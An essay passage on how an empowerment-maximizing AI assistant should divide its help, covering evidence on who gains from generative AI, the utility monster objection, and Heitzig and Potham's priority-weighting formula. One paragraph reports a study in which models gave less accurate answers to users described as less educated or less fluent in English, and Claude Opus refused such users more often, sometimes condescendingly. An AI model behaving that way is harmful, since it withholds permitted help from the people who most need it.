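The evidence from work is mixed on whether educated and experienced people are the easiest to help with AI. They can write better requests and are more likely to notice a bad answer, but several large studies found that people with less education or experience were easier to help.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) describe a late 2025 experiment that asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss. Participants had to read several sources of information, work out what was going wrong in the business and propose a solution. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They compared people who had completed more than half of a degree after high school with people who had completed less than half or had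 never started one.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation is a measure of how spread out scores are). AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which closed about three-quarters of the gap. Scores among people with AI still varied a good deal, so the gap did not narrow simply because everyone reached the maximum. In the chat logs, the more educated participants used the assistant somewhat better, for instance by giving more detailed instructions. The less educated participants still gained more because the assistant supplied the reasoning and writing that they found hardest.

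Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked follow-up questions. Among the less educated participants, those who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, so some of the benefit remained. They still scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than the more educated participants who had used it. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the first task however little effort they made, but did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked at the task themselves. The follow-up came immediately and covered the same problem, so it gives little evidence about lasting skill.

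Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond had earlier found a similar pattern when they studied the introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 customer support agents. According to Cruces and colleagues' summary, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by roughly 30% to 34%, while the most experienced hardly changed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, suggests this is probably because the assistant spread the best agents' methods to everyone else. The best agents already used those methods, so they had less to gain.

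In two other experiments that Cruces and colleagues review, AI also helped initially weaker performers more. In one, with 758 management consultants, those in the lower half improved by about 43% and those in the upper half by about 17%. In the other, with 444 college-educated professionals, AI improved the quality of the work and cut the time it took.

The results for software developers conflict. Three field experiments with a total of 4,867 developers found that a coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, and that less experienced developers gained more. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) used data on more than 160,000 developers and found the gains concentrated among experienced developers, with little sign of any benefit for people early in their careers. Part of the difference may be that experimenters gave developers the tool, whereas developers in everyday work decide for themselves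 whether and how to use it.

The clearest case of AI help favoring people who were already doing well comes from Kenya, where Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners access to AI business advice. Cruces and colleagues report no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a research review, traces the difference to the advice owners followed. Owners of stronger businesses tended to act on suggestions specific to their business, while the others tended to act on generic recommendations.

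The menu calculation would predict roughly this result. An owner who asks for advice gets many suggestions and has to pick the right ones, so someone who chooses less well can end up worse off with a longer list. The study did not test this explanation, and generic advice may instead have been bad for struggling businesses.

Inexperienced people can also gain more from AI than experienced ones, but their gains may depend on local resources. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined registrations of more than 12.8 million new firms in China. After the release of ChatGPT, registrations rose in places that already had more people with AI-related skills, and the whole increase came from small firms and first-time founders. Registrations don't measure whether the new firms made money or survived.

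Training can change who benefits from AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) treats skill in working with AI as separate from knowledge of the subject, and tests this in an education experiment. Structured guidance and training reduced the differences between users' results without lowering the average. Someone who looks hard to empower may therefore look much easier to empower after an hour of training.

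### Answers for users with less English or schooling

In the studies of work, everyone in a treatment group had access to the same assistant. But an assistant can give some users worse answers than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this with GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3-8B. They gave each model 1,817 multiple-choice questions, preceded by a short biography of the supposed user. Some biographies described people with little schooling or limited English.

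On a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for these users than when given no biography. On 1,000 science questions, the drop was smaller, and for GPT-4 it was not statistically significant. Users who had both little schooling and limited English generally got the least accurate answers. Claude Opus refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% without a biography, and some of its refusals were openly condescending.

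Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The test was also artificial, since people rarely introduce themselves before a science question, and the researchers acknowledge that invented biographies can exaggerate stereotypes. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) instead started with 174,000 writing requests from real users. They produced 190,911 versions that varied in English fluency and gave them to 34 openly available models. The models reproduced weaknesses in vocabulary and rhetoric, though not spelling mistakes, and their answers to the least fluent requests were substantially worse than their answers to the most fluent ones.

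Asking in a language other than English can also lower the quality of the answer. *NaijaFacts* (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about Nigerian statistics in each of five languages. The six leading commercial models were most accurate in English, then in Nigerian Pidgin, then in Hausa and Igbo, and least accurate in Yorùbá. This order matches the amount of text on the web in each language. Two small models adapted for Nigeria did far worse and showed the same decline, so training in a language did not by itself give them the facts.

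Other languages show little or no such gap. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. The English advantage ranged from −0.2 to 2.5 percentage points and was not statistically significant, though the study could easily have missed a gap of less than about 5 points. The two studies may differ because Persian is more common on the web than Yorùbá and engineering is the same subject in every country. But each model got between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other, so a Persian speaker and an English speaker could get different answers to the same question even when average accuracy is the same in both languages.

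### What it costs to process a language

Some languages cost more to process even when the answers are equally good. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages, using seven different programs to split the text. The table gives some of the results as multiples of the English count.

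| Language | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2024 | Qwen 2.5, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.70 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 | 5.15 |
| Guarani | 2.53 | 2.11 | 2.39 |
| Yorùbá | 4.63 | 3.14 | 4.24 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 3.83 |

How much a person's language adds to the cost of serving them depends on the system. A Hindi speaker costs about 1.5 times as much as an English speaker with OpenAI's 2024 program and about five times as much with Qwen's, but for an Amharic speaker Qwen's is the cheaper of the two. Câmara runs a company that develops language models for markets like these, but an independent audit, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026), found costs in the same direction. Using programming lessons, it found that Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's 2024 program, compared with Câmara's 1.69. The audit also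 points out that a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, so a limit of 128,000 tokens holds only as much Bengali as 82,000 tokens would hold of English. Both studies tested older programs, and newer ones may have narrowed the gaps.

If the library's budget pays for computing, these multiples reduce a person's gain per unit of help. In Example 2, B had an n/r of 4 hours and began to get help once the budget passed 2 hours. If he used Amharic and each hour of help cost 6.76 times as much, his n/r would be 27 hours and he would get nothing until the budget passed 25 hours, even though his needs, his abilities and the quality of the help would be the same. If the library's scarce resource were staff time, the extra tokens would make little difference.

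### Which kinds of help favor whom

Differences in what the AI supplied may explain some of the disagreement among the studies of work. In customer support and in the Argentine experiment, it supplied much of the reasoning and wording that the task required, and less skilled people gained more. In Kenya it supplied advice that owners had to sort through and carry out themselves, and the stronger owners gained more. So AI probably helps less skilled people more when it supplies finished work, and more skilled people more when it supplies advice that needs judgment. The conflicting results for software developers show that this rule is incomplete. The pattern may also change as AI improves. In a model by Benzell and Myers (2026), cited by Cruces and colleagues, inequality can rise at some levels of AI capability and fall at others.

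Fluency has a more consistent effect. Where researchers found a difference in the quality of answers, fluent English got better ones, and processing costs were lower for English than for most other languages. An assistant may therefore need few resources to help a newcomer with good English on an unfamiliar task, but more to help an equally inexperienced Yorùbá speaker, who also gets worse answers. An assistant that follows the sum rule could favor inexperienced people in one group of users and neglect them in another.

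None of these studies measured empowerment. They counted resolved issues, graded emails, profits and correct answers, and a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more control. A support agent who resolves 34% more issues an hour may have no more control than before over what happens next. The experiment in *Generative AI in Action* shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but just as many customers came back within three days. In terms of individual power, most of the work experiments come closest to measuring C(g), the chance of attaining a goal, for a single goal that an employer or researcher chose. An experiment on empowerment would have to give people equal help and compare how much more often they attained each of many goals, including ones nobody had assigned to them.

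## The utility monster objection applied to empowerment

An assistant that follows the sum rule may spend all its time on whoever is easiest to empower. Philosophers have debated the same problem for fifty years, with happiness in place of control, as an objection to utilitarianism. In its simplest form, utilitarianism tells people to do whatever produces the most total happiness. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain far more happiness from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Maximizing total happiness would then require sacrificing everyone else "in the monster's maw".

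Nozick described the utility monster in only two sentences, in a discussion of animals. He was examining the view that people may sacrifice an animal whenever doing so raises total happiness, but may not sacrifice a person for that reason. He remarked that this view would make animals too subordinate to people if people always gained more from an animal's death than the animal lost.

He didn't set the argument out in steps, but it can take this form:

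1. The objective adds up everyone's gains and maximizes the total.
2. One being gains more than anyone else from each unit of resources.
3. Its gain per unit never falls below anyone else's, however much it has received.
4. Maximizing the total therefore means giving it everything.
5. Giving it everything would be wrong.
6. The objective is therefore wrong.

The utility monster objection applies to the library if bits of empowerment replace happiness and hours of help replace resources. The sum rule adds gains by definition, and users clearly differ in how much they gain from an hour of help. It is less clear whether one user's advantage would last, or whether giving that user all the help would be wrong.

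### When one person's gains stay ahead

Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, states the condition exactly. One being gets everything if it would gain more from the last unit available than anyone else would from their first. For a library with ten hours, this means:

E_M′(10) > Eⱼ′(0) for every other user j

Giving the others very little is hardly better than giving them nothing, so Ponthiere also offers a looser definition. A being counts as a monster if each of the others gets at most a fraction S of an equal share. He leaves the value of S open because deciding how small a share is unacceptable is an ethical question.

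In Example 2, where each hour adds a fixed number of outcomes, A is a monster only if the library has few hours to give. With two hours, B gets nothing. With ten he gets 80% of an equal share, and with a hundred he gets 98%.

The logarithm limits how much of the assistant's time even an extraordinary user gets. Suppose A gained a million outcomes an hour instead of 32. The assistant would give her about seven of the ten hours and B the other three. A would then have about 7 million outcomes and B would have 7, so another hour would increase either person's total by a seventh. If A gained a billion outcomes an hour, the division would be almost the same.

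This protection disappears when help multiplies what a person can do. In Example 1, A gains a constant 0.4 bits an hour, so the number of outcomes she can reach grows by about 32% every hour and she stays ahead of B whatever the budget. Help that saves time can have the same effect, because each extra choice from a person's list adds as many bits as the one before. If the assistant also kept lengthening the lists, the gains would rise from hour to hour.

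Empowerment has a ceiling, because nobody can convey more bits than their actions contain. Someone who can press one of 64 buttons once a minute has at most 360 bits of empowerment over the next hour. But the scores in the examples are all below 11 bits, so B could wait a very long time for A to reach such a ceiling.

### Heitzig and Potham's range from 0 to 1

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest that their measure avoids utility monsters. They note that C(g), the discounted chance that a person attains a goal, resembles a utility but always lies between 0 and 1. A being with unlimited utility therefore cannot dominate the total.

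That would be true if the assistant added up each person's chance of reaching a single goal. Nobody could contribute more than 1 to the total, and once A was certain to reach her goal, the remaining hours would go to others. But this cap doesn't limit how fast a person can gain. If each hour raised A's chance by 0.05 and B's by 0.04, and both started at zero, A would get all ten hours and still have only a 0.5 chance of reaching her goal.

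Individual power combines a person's chances of attaining many goals, and it grows without limit as the list of attainable goals gets longer. Power in independent situations adds up, so a person with 3 bits in each of a hundred such situations has 300 bits, even though no C(g) exceeds 1. An assistant that added up individual power across people could therefore still face a utility monster.

The protection comes from how the two authors combine people's scores. They prove that under several of their axioms, the assistant must apply a function to each person's power and add the results, and that only three kinds of function are possible. The first counts each further bit for more than the last, the second counts every bit equally (the sum rule), and the third levels off as a person's power grows.

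Heitzig and Potham's Limited Trade-Off axiom leaves only the third. It requires that some losses to one person be so serious that no gain to another, equally powerful person could make up for them. Under the sum rule, a large enough gain can make up for any loss. The axiom therefore lets Heitzig and Potham escape the utility monster, but a defender of the sum rule would reject it. A designer who adopted their measure for its 0-to-1 range but then added the scores would lose this protection.

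### Parfit's reply, and a crowd in place of a monster

The best-known reply to Nozick is that nobody can really imagine his monster. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, points out that giving one being all of humanity's resources would produce the most happiness only if its life were millions of times as worth living as anyone else's. He argues that people have no idea what such a life would be like, and that they can't test a moral principle on a case they can't imagine. In the same essay, he holds that a principle can fail because of technically impossible cases if people can imagine them, so his objection is not merely that the monster could never exist.

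Ponthiere answers that a utility monster needs a high rate of gain but not a high level of well-being. In his example, two people divide a cake, and one of them gains much more well-being from each slice. He finds the division that maximizes their total well-being, which gives her nearly all the cake. He then lowers her well-being by a fixed amount, so that she is worse off than the other person however much cake she gets. The division that maximizes the total stays the same.

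The same thing happened in Example 2 when A and B gained outcomes at the same rate. B got all ten hours, which makes him a monster by Ponthiere's definition, although he still finished with less control than A.

A very high level of empowerment, measured in bits, is also much easier to imagine than a very high level of happiness. If Ruth could use her phone to switch each of a thousand lamps on or off, and had time to set them all, she would have a thousand bits. Someone who can choose among 4 outcomes has 2 bits, but nobody would think Ruth's life was 500 times better. The objection is therefore stronger against an assistant that maximizes bits than against utilitarianism, because Ruth would benefit far less from the lamps than Nozick's monster does from what it takes.

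Ponthiere defines a collective utility monster as a group whose members together take nearly everything, although none of them could do so alone. Suppose a hundred other people come to Paul's library, and each of the 101 users can achieve 4 outcomes. An hour of help adds one outcome for Paul and about 1.026 for each of the others. Under the sum rule, the assistant divides its ten hours equally among the other hundred, six minutes each, and Paul gets nothing. This produces a total gain of about 3.65 bits, which is less than a thousandth of a bit more than an equal split among all 101 would produce.

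If the same people came back the next week and had kept what they gained, Paul would get an equal share from then on, because the others would have used up their small advantage. If a hundred new people came every week, he would never get any help, whereas equal shares would give him about five hours over a year.

Parfit also thought that a crowd could be a utility monster. He imagined a vast population whose lives, with nothing but "muzak and potatoes", are barely worth living, but who together have more happiness than a smaller population of much happier people. He was asking how many people there should be, whereas the people at the library already exist and are competing for the same hours.

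Ponthiere argues that people who live longer than others could be utility monsters, because a longer life makes a person's well-being more sensitive to resources. One long-lived person couldn't realistically take everything, but a large group could if their advantage in years were big enough. An assistant that added up bits over each user's remaining life could favor younger users in the same way. A skill worth 0.1 bits a year would count for 5 bits for a user with fifty years left and 2 bits for one with twenty, even if both learned it equally fast. Heitzig and Potham sketch a version of their objective that scores each person's power over a lifetime, and suggest that life expectancy could inform how much future power counts.

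A designer has a more practical reason than a philosopher to worry about crowds. A library's assistant only has to treat the library's visitors acceptably, while a moral principle may have to give acceptable answers in every imaginable case. The assistant is unlikely to meet anyone like Nozick's monster, but it could easily meet a hundred people who take slightly less effort to help than Paul.

### Chappell's reply, and a monster who starts with nothing

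Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, questions whether it would be wrong to give one being everything. Many people dislike Nozick's case because the monster takes things that belong to others, so Chappell considers only resources that nobody owns yet. The library's hours are also unowned until the assistant assigns them. Nozick's own solution was to limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever good it would achieve, but such a limit would not entitle Paul to any of the hours.

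Chappell then imagines a being that cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment. Anything that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of agony. Maximizing total well-being would mean giving it all the unowned resources, which he thinks is very plausibly right. If so, it isn't absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's.

He offers two explanations of why Nozick's monster seems so much worse. First, people who try to imagine it instead imagine a creature whose happiness has a modest upper limit, and feeding everyone to that creature would reduce total happiness. Second, people care more about gains to those who are badly off, and Nozick's monster needn't be badly off.

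Chappell uses a gamble to support the idea of an upper limit. It seems irrational to give up fifty more good years for a coin toss between a hundred good years and instant death, so a hundred good years are probably worth less than twice as much as fifty. He suggests this may be because a normal lifespan is long enough for the projects that matter most to a person. Suffering, by contrast, has no plausible limit.

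Empowerment instead has a lower limit of 0 bits, while its upper limit depends on what people can do and may be very high. So the explanation that people have misjudged the total doesn't apply here. In Example 1, anyone can check that giving A everything produces more bits.

Concern for the badly off does apply to empowerment, but it supports the sum rule only up to a point. Suppose there are ten hours to divide between A, who starts with no control at all and gains 0.4 bits an hour, and B, who starts with 2 bits and gains 0.1 an hour. The first five hours would raise A to B's 2 bits, and it is easy to agree that she should have them. The sum rule also gives her the other five, which take her to 4 bits while B stays at 2.

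Chappell discusses a case in which some people would prefer to spread the benefits. The suffering being is at −220 and nine other people are at −200. Each of ten resources can raise the being by two points or one of the others by one. Giving the being all ten brings everyone to −200, whereas sharing them equally leaves the being at −218 and the others at −199. Chappell prefers the first option because he thinks it would be unfair to treat people identically when some have greater needs and a greater capacity to benefit.

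In his case, the same individual has both the greater need and the greater capacity to benefit. At the library, Paul may have the greater need and Ruth the greater capacity, and the sum rule counts only capacity. Giving extra weight to people with little control would help Paul. But Chappell mentions Theron Pummer's concern that if one person were far worse off than everyone else, the extra weight could justify greatly harming all the others to give that person the slightest relief.

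### Control over a shared world

Nozick's monster harms other people only by using up things they need. If there were plenty of everything, it could be as happy as it liked without harming anyone. Control is different because people often want to decide the same thing, and two people can't both have the final say over it, however many resources the assistant has.

The sum rule can produce something like a utility monster even when people are exactly alike. Suppose A and B share a reading room with a thermostat that has eight settings. If the assistant gives A sole control, she has 3 bits of empowerment and B has none. If each picks a setting and a coin toss decides whose choice applies, each gets the setting they chose 9 times in 16 when the other picks at random. This gives each of them about 0.78 bits, for a total of about 1.57. The sum rule therefore favors sole control over the coin toss,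 although neither person gains more from the thermostat than the other.

A fixed schedule of turns would also avoid the loss. Whoever had the thermostat that day would have 3 bits, so the total would always be 3. The sum rule does not favor this arrangement over leaving A in charge forever, because the total is the same.

The presence of other people can also limit how much the assistant favors a utility monster, because power that A gets at B's expense adds less to the total than power over something that affects nobody else. This limit applies only if the assistant's model of the world includes the effect on B, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they did not investigate how people influence one another's power.

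### Total control and separate persons

A serious defense of the sum rule is that it counts Paul's bits as much as Ruth's, and gives an hour to someone else instead of him only when that person would gain at least as much from it. In Example 1, an equal split gives B half a bit more than the sum rule does, but gives A 2 bits less. A could reasonably ask why B's half bit should matter more than her 2 bits.

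Defenders of the sum rule can also appeal to self-interest. Someone with an even chance of being A or B could expect 3 bits on average under the sum rule, but only 2.25 under an equal split. A cautious person might still prefer the equal split because it guarantees at least 1.5 bits, while the sum rule could leave them with 1. Chappell's gamble with years of life suggests that such caution can be rational if doubling the amount of something doesn't double its value.

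John Rawls objected to this way of reasoning in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because the same person gets both. Rawls argued that utilitarianism applies the same reasoning to a whole society, and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* makes a similar point. A dental patient puts up with some pain to avoid worse pain later, but there is "no social entity with a good" that could accept one person's loss in exchange for another's gain. If Ruth gets Paul's hours, Paul gets none of the bits she gains.

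The utility monster objection fits the sum rule unusually well. When people do not affect one another, maximizing the sum of their empowerment is the same as maximizing the capacity of one combined channel, so the assistant divides its hours as it would if all its users were parts of one agent.

Utilitarians can reply that Ruth is a separate person too. Whatever the division, somebody will have less than they could have had, and the fact that people are separate does not determine who that should be. Ikeda (2010), in *ロールズの功利主義批判と「人格の区分の重視」*, reads Rawls in a way that partly avoids this reply. On this reading, Rawls's main complaint is that utilitarianism treats people as containers for satisfaction, rather than that it allows unequal policies. He contrasts utilitarianism with ordinary morality, which gives each person a right to a justification that makes sense from their own point of view.

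The library could justify its choice better in some cases than in others. In Example 1, it could tell B that A would have lost four times as much as the extra half bit B would have gained. It would have a much weaker justification for giving Paul nothing because the hundred other users are slightly easier to empower. An equal share for him would have taken less than four seconds from each of the others' six minutes.

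## Giving extra weight to people with less power

A designer who thinks it wrong to leave Paul with nothing can still have the assistant add up people's gains, but count a gain for more when the person who receives it has less power. This is priority weighting, and philosophers call the moral view behind it prioritarianism. Heitzig and Potham's objective includes a version in which a single number, ξ (xi), sets how strong the weighting is. When ξ is low, the person whose power is easier to raise still gets most of the help.

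### Priority, equality and maximin

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) begins with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. They can move to a city, where the child with the handicap would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other child would from the city. Nagel thinks it is still more urgent to help the child with the handicap, though a large enough benefit to the healthy child could outweigh this. In both this example and the library's, the person who has less would also gain less.

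Parfit's version of this idea is the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Utilitarians often favor badly off people too, because they tend to be easier to help, but the Priority View favors them even when they are harder to help. It doesn't specify how much greater the benefits to better-off people must be to outweigh theirs, and Parfit thinks people can only use their judgment.

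Prioritarians don't have to value equality. Parfit observes that people at high altitudes find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, prioritarians think a benefit to Paul matters more because he has so little control, and would matter just as much if Ruth didn't exist. An egalitarian objects to the gap between them. Suppose the assistant locked Ruth out of half the services she uses, without saving Paul any time. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that this would be an improvement in one respect, even if it was bad overall. A prioritarian sees nothing good in it. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection to egalitarianism, and considers it forceful but not decisive.

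The maximin rule makes the lowest score as high as possible, so any gain to the person with the least, however small, outweighs any gain to anyone else. Parfit suggests that Rawls's difference principle is an extreme version of the Priority View, because it gives absolute priority to the worst-off group. But Rawls applied the principle only to the basic structure of society, and only together with principles of equal liberty and equal opportunity, so he didn't intend it as a rule for how an assistant should divide its working week.

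Parfit's weights apply to benefits, not to resources. An extra hour of help often does more for someone who has little, and a utilitarian already counts that. The Priority View also gives the resulting benefit extra weight because the person has less. This makes sense only if each unit on the scale is an equal benefit whoever receives it, so that a rise from 9 to 10 is worth as much to a person as a rise from 99 to 100.

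### Heitzig and Potham's formula

Heitzig and Potham combine the individual power I of everyone the assistant serves into one number:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Each person contributes a term 2^(−ξI), which roughly measures how much power they lack. When ξ is 1, someone with 0 bits contributes 1, someone with 1 bit ½, and someone with 2 bits ¼, so anyone who can attain k goals with certainty contributes 1/k. The assistant maximizes P by minimizing the sum of these terms. The logarithm in front converts the result back into bits and doesn't affect which division is best when the assistant knows what each division would lead to.

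If Paul is g bits behind Ruth, the formula counts a small gain to him 2^(ξg) times as much as an equal gain to her. With ξ at 1, his gains count twice as much when he is one bit behind and four times as much when he is two bits behind. With ξ at 3, they count eight times as much when he is one bit behind.

When ξ is close to 0, a person's shortfall is roughly 1 − ξI ln 2, which is linear in I, so the assistant behaves almost as it would under the sum rule. As ξ grows, the shortfall of the person with the least power makes up most of the sum. At ξ = 10, someone with 1 bit has a shortfall about a thousand times as large as someone with 2 bits, and the assistant comes close to maximin.

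### The axioms behind it

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions. P must depend only on people's scores, and swapping two people's scores must not change it (anonymity). P must also rise whenever anybody's score rises. If someone has the same score under two plans, that score must not affect which plan ranks higher. These conditions, together with one of those below, lead to the sum described earlier, in which each person's score enters separately.

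They also make P prioritarian in Parfit's sense, although Heitzig and Potham call ξ an inequality-aversion parameter. Paul's shortfall depends only on his own score, and levelling down always lowers P.

Another condition is that the ranking of plans must stay the same if every goal takes longer to reach, so that everyone's discounted chances shrink by the same factor. Shrinking all the chances this way subtracts the same number of bits from every score, so the ranking can depend only on the differences between people's scores. This condition narrows the choice to three kinds of function, including the sum rule.

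Two axioms besides Limited Trade-Off count against the sum rule. The disempowerment focus requires P to stay the same when an all-powerful person joins the population, but under the sum rule the total would become infinite. The Pigou–Dalton principle requires P to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order, but under the sum rule such a transfer makes no difference.

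A defender of the sum rule could reject all three. Heitzig and Potham say they chose strong inequality aversion because their main worry is disempowerment, and this reason will persuade people who share that worry. The derivation is still useful to a designer who has already decided to give priority to the less powerful, because the designer then only has to choose the size of ξ.

The Pigou–Dalton principle also gives little guidance about people who are hard to help, because it covers only transfers in which one person gains exactly what the other loses. In Example 1, A loses 0.4 bits for each hour moved to B, and B gains only 0.1. Economists compare transfers like this to carrying water in a leaky bucket. The principle doesn't determine how much loss is acceptable, so whoever chooses ξ must decide.

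### Example 1 with priority weighting

A and B each start with 1 bit, and the assistant has ten hours. Under the sum rule, A gets all of them. Suppose the assistant maximizes P instead, treating the bits in the example as individual power. If A gets x hours, it minimizes:

2^(−ξ(1 + 0.4x)) + 2^(−ξ(2 − 0.1x))

At the best division, unless one person gets everything, moving a minute either way changes the sum by nothing. This gives:

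0.4 × 2^(−ξI_A) = 0.1 × 2^(−ξI_B)

I_A − I_B = (1/ξ) log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2/ξ

A therefore finishes 2/ξ bits ahead of B. This means A gets 2 + 4/ξ hours and B gets the remaining 8 − 4/ξ.

| ξ | Hours for A | Hours for B | Final bits (A, B) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 10 | 0 | 5, 1 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3.4, 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 4/3 | 5 | 5 | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2.6, 1.6 | 4.2 |
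| 3 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 2.33, 1.67 | 4.0 |
| No upper limit (maximin) | 2 | 8 | 1.8, 1.8 | 3.6 |

When ξ is 0.5 or less, B still gets no hours despite the weighting. When ξ is 1, A still gets more hours than B, even though she ends up with far more power. B gets more than half of the hours only when ξ is above 4/3. Amartya Sen's weak equity axiom would give the larger share to the person who gets less out of the same amount, so here it requires ξ to be above 4/3.

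In their 2025 account of the objective, Heitzig and Potham advise a ξ of at least 1 and give 1 as an example, which is the second row of the table. They also predict that the assistant will generally split resources equally between two people, assuming that both turn resources into power in the same way. Under that assumption, the prediction holds as long as each hour adds at most slightly more than the one before. But A and B convert hours at different rates, and an equal split is best for them only at one value of ξ.

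Priority weighting does change how a growing budget is divided. Under the sum rule, B gets nothing, however large the budget. With ξ at 1, A gets the first five hours, which put her 2 bits ahead, and B then gets four of every five hours. Even if A gained a thousand times as much per hour as B, her lead would stop growing at about 10 bits. A utility monster like the one in Example 1 therefore can't keep taking the whole budget.

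Even with this extra weight, A can receive all the help for a long time. With ten hours available and ξ at 1, B gets nothing if his gain is below 0.025 bits an hour, a sixteenth of A's. The people who take the most time to help are the most likely to fall below such a threshold, and a small library may never have enough hours to reach them.

The same ξ can have a much stronger effect when people start with very unequal power. In Example 2, A could already bring about 64 outcomes and B only 4, and the sum rule gave A six of the ten hours. With ξ at 1, A gets about 24 minutes and B gets the rest. B finishes with 3.8 bits instead of 3, A with 6.3 instead of 8, and the total falls from 11 bits to about 10. With a budget of two hours, priority weighting gives B both hours, while the sum rule gave him none.

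### Weight per bit and help per hour

The formula gives extra weight to each bit that a less powerful person gains, but not to the hours spent on that person. Suppose Paul has no control and an hour of help would add 0.1 bits, while Ruth has 1 bit and an hour would add another. With ξ at 1, the hour would reduce Paul's shortfall by about 0.07, from 1 to 0.93, and Ruth's by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.25. The assistant therefore helps Ruth, even though Paul's gain counts for well over twice as much per bit. It would help Paul instead only if ξ were above about 2.4.

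Very strong priority has the opposite fault. Suppose B in Example 1 gained only 0.01 bits an hour. With ξ at 3, he would get about 5.4 of the ten hours and gain 0.05 bits from them. A would have gained nearly 2.2 bits from the same hours. Maximin would give B almost 9.8 hours, for a gain of 0.1 bits. That uses nearly all the hours on a change B might not notice, though defenders of maximin can say that nobody has a stronger claim than the person with the least.

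If B could gain nothing, plain maximin would give the assistant no reason to help A either, because the lowest score would stay the same. P rises whenever anyone's power rises, whatever the value of ξ, so it would still give the assistant a reason to help A.

Priority weighting also only partly corrects for an assistant underrating someone. If the assistant underestimates how consistently Paul chooses, it undervalues a longer menu for him, but it also underestimates his power, so it gives each bit he gains more weight. In the earlier menu example, with ξ at 1, the weighting raises the estimated benefit from a third of the true benefit to a little over half, which may still be too low for him to get help.

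### How far the formula protects a person's last bit

Heitzig and Potham also prove a result about losses (Corollary 4.1). If several people have 1 bit of power each, taking one person's bit away lowers P no matter how much power k of the others gain, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ at 3, k is 7. Eight people with 1 bit each have shortfalls of ⅛, which add up to 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person's shortfall rises to 1. Even if the other seven gained so much power that their shortfalls almost vanished, the total would still be slightly above 1, so the assistant won't make the trade. By the same arithmetic, when the assistant is deciding whom to help, raising one person from 0 bits to 1 is better than any gains to seven others who start at 1 bit.

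When everyone starts with 1 bit, the assistant won't take one person's only bit to benefit seven others, however much they gain, but it will if eight others each gain slightly more than 1 bit. Nine people with 1 bit each have a total shortfall of 9/8. If one drops to 0 and the other eight rise to just over 2 bits, the total falls slightly below 9/8, so the assistant makes the trade.

With ξ at 1, the corollary protects a person against only one other. To protect Paul's last bit against the hundred other users at the library, the designer would have to set ξ at about 6.7. A small gain to someone one bit behind would then count about a hundred times as much as the same gain to the person ahead, and the split in Example 1 would be close to maximin, with B getting 7.4 of the ten hours. A ξ high enough to protect one person against a crowd also makes the AI give up a large gain to one person for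 a much smaller gain to another who has less power.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this degree of inequality aversion may seem extreme, and suggest that the idea of minimal individual rights could justify it. But a right doesn't usually lapse because an eighth person would benefit. A designer who wanted Paul to have such a right could set it separately, as a minimum number of hours or a minimum level of power. In Example 1, guaranteeing B two hours and using the sum rule to allocate the rest would lower the total from 6 bits to 5.4.

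The formula handles competition for help better when everyone starts with equal power. In the earlier case of 101 users with 4 outcomes each, Paul got nothing because each of the others gained 2.6% more outcomes per hour than he did. With ξ at 1, this small disadvantage only reduces his share, to about three minutes of the ten hours, or roughly half an equal share.

### Equal time and proportional fairness

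The fairer schedulers in mobile networks commonly use a rule called proportional fairness. A division among customers is proportionally fair if switching to any other division would produce percentage gains and losses that add up to zero or less. The scheduler finds this division by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of what each customer receives.

In Example 1, let each person's gain from the assistant take the place of the traffic they receive. The assistant then maximizes:

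log(0.4x) + log(0.1(10 − x))

The rates 0.4 and 0.1 only add constants, so each person gets five hours. The split would be the same if B gained only 0.01 bits an hour. P with ξ at 4/3 happens to give the same split in this example, but it would cut B's share to about 3.9 hours if his rate fell to 0.05 bits an hour.

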